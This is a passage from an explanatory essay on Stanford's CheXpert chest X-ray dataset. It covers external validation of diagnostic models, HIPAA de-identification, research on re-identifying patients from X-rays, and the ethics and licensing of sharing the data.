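| Pleural effusion | 0.621 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.642 |
| Edema | 0.550 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.618 |
| Atelectasis | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Consolidation | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.551 | 0.455 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.517 | 0.492 |
| Average | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.578 | 0.537 |

On average, five of the eight models did significantly better than the radiologists on the NIH images, and none did significantly worse. Both the models and the radiologists scored lower on cardiomegaly on this set, which suggests that the NIH cases were harder rather than that the models failed to generalize. But different radiologists read the two sets, which weakens this inference.

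Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that their models generalized better to other hospitals than Zech's because newer public datasets are larger and better labeled. They didn't test that explanation, and others are possible. Zech scored only pneumonia, which is not among the five findings they scored. CheXpert also comes from a single hospital, so models trained on it couldn't learn the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals that inflated Zech's combined score. CheXpedition and CheXternal used the same 420 images, so the second study doesn't independently confirm the first.

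Other imaging models have often done worse. In a Johns Hopkins review, 70 of 86 algorithms scored lower on outside data, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. About a quarter lost at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Exploring Model Generalizability*, which summarizes the same review.

### Photographs of film

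Much of the world still reads X-rays on film. Clinics without digital systems could use a model if it worked on phone photos, so both studies tested models on photos that a physician took of the Stanford test images on a computer monitor. In CheXpedition, the mean AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.916. In CheXternal, the average MCC fell from 0.570 to 0.534, and three of the eight models did significantly worse on the photos than radiologists did on the original images.

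The *CheXphoto* (2020) dataset supplied photographed and digitally altered versions of 10,507 CheXpert X-rays to help developers prepare for photos. In the Stanford ML Group's competition, a June 2020 entry from a team called LTTS scored 0.91 under "digital" but only 0.742 on film. The "digital" score is probably for photos of a monitor, because *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data* (2022) describes the hidden test photos as split into monitor and film sets.

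The monitor photos show Stanford patients, while the films came from lung hospitals in Vietnam, so the gap of nearly 0.17 combines a change of medium with a change of hospital. Separating the two effects would require photographing the same X-rays both on film and on a monitor. By October 2021, an entry from Macao Polytechnic Institute had narrowed the gap, reaching 0.850 on film and 0.89 on "digital".

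### Blood clots in Dresden

The Radiological Society of North America provided 9,446 CT scans for a 2020 competition to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung's arteries. Gichoya and colleagues used a "Stanford subset" of the dataset in their race study, so some of the scans came from Stanford. The entrants' code was public under the competition's rules, so doctors in Germany could later run the second-placed model on their own patients' scans.

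*External validation of a top-ranked model* (Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 1,038 patients in Dresden, 511 of whom had a clot. The AUC was 0.94. At the chosen cutoff, the model flagged 80% of the patients with clots and 3% of those without.

The model missed clots more often in smaller arteries. It caught all 136 cases in the central arteries but missed 55 of 303 in the medium-sized branches and 45 of 72 that were confined to the smallest branches. Doctors disagree about how much the smallest clots matter, and the competition hadn't focused on them. A hospital that wanted to find them would learn little from the overall AUC about how well the model does so.

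The test also exposed errors in the human labels. When a radiologist rechecked the model's 17 apparent false alarms, five were real clots. The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the team chose the model's cutoff using the same patients it was tested on and excluded scans with ambiguous reports.

### From benchmark scores to patients

A model's measurements can get worse while its AUC stays almost the same. EchoNet-Dynamic's model estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Kumar and Blaivas (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* that the model's average error rose from 4.1 to 6.0 percentage points on outside data, while its AUC for heart failure fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The increase in error would matter more to a doctor who used the estimate to choose a treatment.

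A model's accuracy can depend on the imaging device as well as the hospital. Kumar and Blaivas write that ultrasound models trained on one manufacturer's large machines often lose several points of AUC on handheld devices or another maker's images. Their table of approved products lists EchoNet-Dynamic's results as evidence for Us2.ai's heart software. Results for one model can show that the task is feasible, but a buyer still needs tests of the product itself.

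Public benchmarks also become less useful as tests when developers tune their models to them, which can happen with MIMIC-CXR's official test set as it now does with CheXpert's. Training on several public datasets also leaves fewer hospitals for external testing. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) describes a model trained on MIMIC-CXR and three other chest X-ray datasets, including one from two hospitals in Vietnam. Pooling data this way may well produce a better model, but data from those hospitals can't then be used to test it externally.

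Most research groups and companies have limited access to the data they need for external validation, according to Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) in *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*. *Copycats* (2024) finds that community platforms fall short of recommended practice for sharing and documenting medical datasets. A team that downloads a poorly documented copy could unknowingly train on images that it later uses for testing.

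Even a model that passes a fair external test may not help the doctors who use it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) had 140 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 cases, with and without AI predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding on a scale from 0 to 100, and the team measured how far these estimates were from the reference answer.

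AI's effect on each radiologist's average error ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a worsening of 1.3. The half who benefited most improved by about 0.5 points on average, while the other half got worse by about 0.4, so the overall gain was close to zero. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit. The AI's accuracy mattered more, because wrong predictions made the radiologists' answers worse. The experiment measured only diagnoses, so it can't show whether patients would have been healthier. To learn that, researchers would need to follow patients whose doctors use the model in ordinary care.

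## Removing identities, and deciding who may use the data

Nobody asked CheXpert's patients for permission to publish their X-rays. Stanford Hospital's institutional review board, an ethics committee for research on people, approved the project. Garbin and colleagues explain that institutional and federal guidelines waive individual consent for de-identified data. The hospital didn't notify patients directly, though it tells all patients in its general privacy notice that researchers may receive their information, subject to privacy law and an independent review.

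Patients can ask the hospital to keep them out of future research, but they can't have their data removed from CheXpert. Removing it now would achieve little, because Stanford can't delete the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

One question on the datasheet is whether anyone could identify individuals from the dataset, directly or by combining it with other data. Garbin and colleagues, including Lungren, answer "No". They also answer "No" to a question about sensitive data, which is plainly wrong, because health data is one of the examples in the question and CheXpert consists of X-rays labeled with diseases. Their answer about identifying individuals needs testing, because the case for waiving consent depends on it.

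### Two legal routes

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on medical privacy, limits what hospitals may do with records that identify patients. Those limits no longer apply once a hospital de-identifies the records, which it can do in two ways.

Under "safe harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, record numbers and dates more specific than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under "expert determination", a qualified expert must conclude that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, even with other reasonably available information.

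Safe harbor is easier to check, but its fixed list of identifiers can't account for new ways to identify people. The list includes fingerprints and voice prints as biometric identifiers but doesn't mention X-rays. Under expert determination, an expert judges the actual risk, so the conclusion can change as software improves. Stanford AIMI used HIPAA's definition to count the identifiers in CheXpert Plus, which suggests it followed safe harbor, but it didn't specify the method in its paper.

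### Cleaning headers, pictures and reports

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, whose headers can hold a patient's name and birth date alongside technical settings. The original CheXpert release avoided this problem by converting the images to JPEG. CheXpert Plus, released in 2024, includes the DICOM files, so a program cleaned the headers and people checked the results. Up to 47 fields remain, such as the exposure time and the machine's manufacturer.

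Identifiers can also appear in the image itself, such as a name in the corner of an X-ray. Garbin and colleagues write that the team left out images containing protected health information, whereas the CheXpert Plus paper describes hiding it. The team may have done both. Mistakes are easy to make at this scale. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) recount in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* that Google and the NIH planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays in 2017. The plan was abandoned two days before the release, when the NIH warned Google that the images still contained personal information.

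The written reports took far more work. Between 25 and 30 annotators spent a year helping to clean the 187,711 reports in CheXpert Plus, which Lungren did not co-author. A language model first marked the identifiers, and a program replaced each one with a realistic fake. To give an invented example, "Compared with 3 May 2011, reviewed by Dr. Ortiz" might become "Compared with 19 August 2013, reviewed by Dr. Lindqvist". A reader can't easily tell a missed real name from the fakes around it.

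The annotators then read every report for identifiers the program had missed, and the team replaced those too. Finally, a radiologist reviewed a list that paired each real identifier with its substitute.

The reports contained 853,878 identifiers, including 538,160 dates. The program missed 23 identifiers completely and 841 in part, together about 0.1% of the total. (The paper gives the partial misses as 0.01%, which is ten times too low.) These counts include only the misses that the annotators caught. The annotators worked from text that the program had already highlighted, which may have drawn their attention away from the rest, so the number of identifiers missed by both is unknown. The realistic fake identifiers are the main protection against those misses.

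### Matching an X-ray to a person

None of this cleaning changes the patient's anatomy. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network on the NIH's chest X-rays to judge whether two images show the same person. On NIH patients not used in training, it had an AUC of 0.994. One version recognized 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart. The network appeared to rely on the shape of the lungs and ribs. Even when the images were shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, the closest match to an NIH image came from the same patient 97.6% of the time.

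The team then tested the network on 16,486 pairs of CheXpert images without retraining it, and it achieved an AUC of 0.987. It recognized 92.5% of the pairs from the same patient and wrongly matched 3.7% of the pairs from different patients.

Matching two CheXpert images reveals nothing new by itself, because the files already group each patient's X-rays together. To put a name to them, an attacker needs another X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen disc or a hospital data breach. The attacker would then compare that image with the whole dataset, where even a small error rate produces many false matches. With one image from each of the 64,540 patients in the training set, the expected number is

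(N − 1) × false-match rate = 64,539 × 0.037 ≈ 2,400

The one correct match would be hard to pick out among the false ones. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. In a set of 6,454 CheXpert images, the closest match showed the right patient 94.4% of the time. But at least that share of the images must have had another image of the same patient in the set, while a real attacker usually wouldn't know whether the person was in CheXpert at all. The full dataset is also about 35 times larger, with more people whose X-rays look alike.

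An attacker who matched a person to an X-ray in the original release would learn their age at each study, sex, disease labels and other X-rays. CheXpert Plus, released in 2024, adds the written reports, ethnicity, type of insurance, body-mass index, whether the patient has died and whether they need an interpreter. It also adds race, which models can recognize from the X-ray anyway. These additions make a match more damaging, but they don't make the images easier to match.

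None of these experiments put a name to a patient. But the question includes indirect identification, so "No" is too strong an answer. It would be fairer to say that identification is unlikely unless someone already has another image of the patient. The problem also extends beyond X-rays. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (2025) describes a single model that matches patients across several types of scan, tested on 11 datasets.

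### Changing the images themselves

Some researchers now try to alter the anatomy in the image just enough to prevent matching. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) compress each X-ray into a code and train a model to gather the identifying information in a small part of that code. They replace that part with a blend from two other patients, then turn the code back into an image. An older method, PriCheXy-Net, warps the image instead.

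They tested both on NIH images. The matching programs had been trained on altered images, as a determined attacker's would be. The last column below gives the AUC of a diagnostic model trained on each version and tested on real X-rays.

| Images | AUC for matching separate studies of a patient | Original image found | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.974 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Compressed and restored only | 0.961 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
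| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

LAPIS makes matching harder but far from impossible. Paul and colleagues put the loss in diagnostic performance at 0.012, but they measured it against images that had already been compressed. Compared with the unaltered X-rays, the loss is 0.026. Emphysema detection showed a clear additional loss, probably because emphysema appears as faint texture that the method disturbs.

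The matching seems to depend partly on how a hospital took the image. When Paul and colleagues compared only images with similar technical properties, the AUC for LAPIS fell to 0.742. They also found that half of the images from patients with repeat X-rays showed a disease, compared with 27% for patients with a single study. The people who are easiest to link across studies are therefore more likely to have images that reveal a disease.

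*Semantics versus Identity* (2025), for example, tests this kind of method on Stanford's images. For now, a hospital that wants useful images and strong privacy also has to control who gets the images.

### A duty to future patients

In 2020, Larson, Magnus, Lungren, Shah and Langlotz, all at Stanford, proposed an ethical framework for sharing clinical data. They argued that once the data has served the patient's care, nobody owns it in the traditional sense, and everyone involved has a duty to use it for future patients. The usual debate is over whether patients or hospitals own it. A year later, Lungren echoed the framework's central claim when he described medical data to Stanford HAI as "a public good."

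Under the framework described in RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era*, hospitals could release de-identified data without individual consent, and patients might not be able to opt out. Hospitals should not sell the data for profit, especially through exclusive deals. Companies could profit from algorithms they build with the data and could fund a hospital's research.

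Everyone who receives the data would take on the hospital's duty to protect privacy. If a CT scan showed a patient's name on a necklace, for instance, the user would have to tell the hospital and discard the data as directed.

David Larson, the lead author, defended the lack of an opt-out by arguing in Borfitz (2020), *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*, that people have long benefited from research on earlier patients, so they should not withhold data that could help later ones. This is a good argument for some duty to contribute, but a weaker one for letting strangers around the world download one's X-rays, because how much people owe surely depends on the risk to them. The framework addresses this by making the duty conditional on privacy.

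Megan Doerr, a genetic counselor at the open-science organization Sage Bionetworks, questioned whether anyone could meet that condition. Doerr agrees that people have a duty to share and worries that opt-outs would make the data more biased, but told Borfitz that "we can't promise anybody that their privacy is going to be protected". Doerr wants scientists to admit this, society to accept the risk collectively through legislation, and the law to compensate people harmed by misuse.

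Doerr also asked who would enforce the rules. A university normally answers for its own researchers, so there is someone to fine, but a large and varied group of outside users may have no one to answer for them. Larson told Borfitz that whoever releases the data should make sure it goes to a trusted partner, and that regulations should penalize people who use technology to identify patients. Penalties may deter known users, but they don't make the images anonymous or compensate anyone. Doerr's objection still stands, and Packhäuser and colleagues strengthened it a year later.

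Doerr pointed out that storing huge collections and reconciling different hospitals' records is expensive, which could exclude scientists with little money. Larson replied that whoever benefits should pay, with public funding if the value is mainly public. The objection matters less for CheXpert, which comes from one hospital and has an 11-gigabyte version that fits on an ordinary laptop, though someone still had to pay for cleaning the reports.

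Doerr described another way to share data. For a mammography contest, Sage Bionetworks decided that it couldn't de-identify the images, so entrants submitted their models and the organizers ran them. Stanford did much the same with CheXpert's hidden test set before making it public. This method protects patients far better than letting people download the images, but the organizers have to do more work and outsiders can't check the images for errors.

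### What users agree to

Larson distinguishes public release from "wide" release, in which only people who identify themselves and agree to be accountable receive the data. To get the *CheXphoto* images, a user reads an agreement, registers and receives a download link by email. This process records that someone agreed, but an email address is weak evidence of that person's identity.

The framework's suggested model for vetting users was All of Us, an NIH research program. Doerr, who chaired the committee developing the program's application process, said the work involved 25 people and would take two to three years. Registration by email is much closer to public release than to that kind of vetting. Stanford AIMI now handles downloads through Redivis, where researchers can review each dataset's access requirements, so checks on some datasets may be stricter.

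CheXphoto's terms forbid users to sell the images, use them commercially or rely on them in patient care. Users may not share copies or the download link, so each colleague has to register separately. They must not try to re-identify anyone, and must report any re-identification to Stanford immediately. The ban on re-identification makes no exception for researchers testing how well the images protect patients' identities, though Stanford would learn of weaknesses through such tests.

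Most of the clauses name a different dataset, "CheXplanation", apparently because someone reused an older agreement. The ban on re-identification names no dataset, so the error doesn't affect it. But the ban on redistribution names the wrong one, so a user who shared the files could argue that the ban didn't cover them.

If someone breaks the rules, Stanford can end their permission and demand all copies back. Users also agree to cover any losses that Stanford suffers from their use of the data. The agreement sets no fine and provides nothing for patients. A user can return digital files and still keep copies, and Stanford has no obvious way to notice a breach. Institutions sometimes discover misuse. Stempniak (2026) reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine learned of such a case on 6 September. Stanford is less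 likely to discover misuse by strangers who gave only an email address.

The agreement also binds only the people who accept it. *Copycats* found poor documentation on community platforms, so someone who finds the images on another site may never see the terms. On Hugging Face, *BenchMD/CheXpert* has the license tag "stanford-aimi" but an empty license file. A visitor who opened the file would not learn that Stanford forbids redistribution or re-identification, though this doesn't prove that anyone reposted the X-rays there.

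### Charging companies

Stanford AIMI's datasets remain free for non-commercial research, but companies now need a license to use them commercially. The center's home page advertises its datasets "for research and commercial use". This is a change from the non-commercial license that Langlotz remembers Lungren proposing.

It doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2020 framework, which supported access for developers as well as researchers. In that respect, the original ban on commercial use was stricter than the framework required. Larson also told Borfitz that hospitals could reasonably charge outside organizations for access, as long as the fee wasn't excessive and no one received exclusive rights.

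The University of California, San Francisco, for example, charges companies $22,500 a year for each dataset in its *Research Data Archive*, accepts only US organizations and approves each use individually. A similar license from Stanford would fit the framework if the fee went toward preparing and hosting the data and any suitable company could buy access on the same terms. If Stanford set the price to make a profit, it would be selling patient data in the way Lungren and his coauthors called unethical.

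Other payments from industry are easier to defend. Stanford AIMI's *Industry Affiliate Program* charges companies between $25,000 and $350,000 a year for benefits such as meetings with researchers and help recruiting students. The listed benefits don't include access to data, so the fees look like the support for research that the framework allows. Stanford also offers to license a patented method for cleaning up phone photos of X-rays. Lungren is one of the inventors. A company that licensed the method would be paying for an invention, which the framework permits even when the inventors developed it using patients' images.
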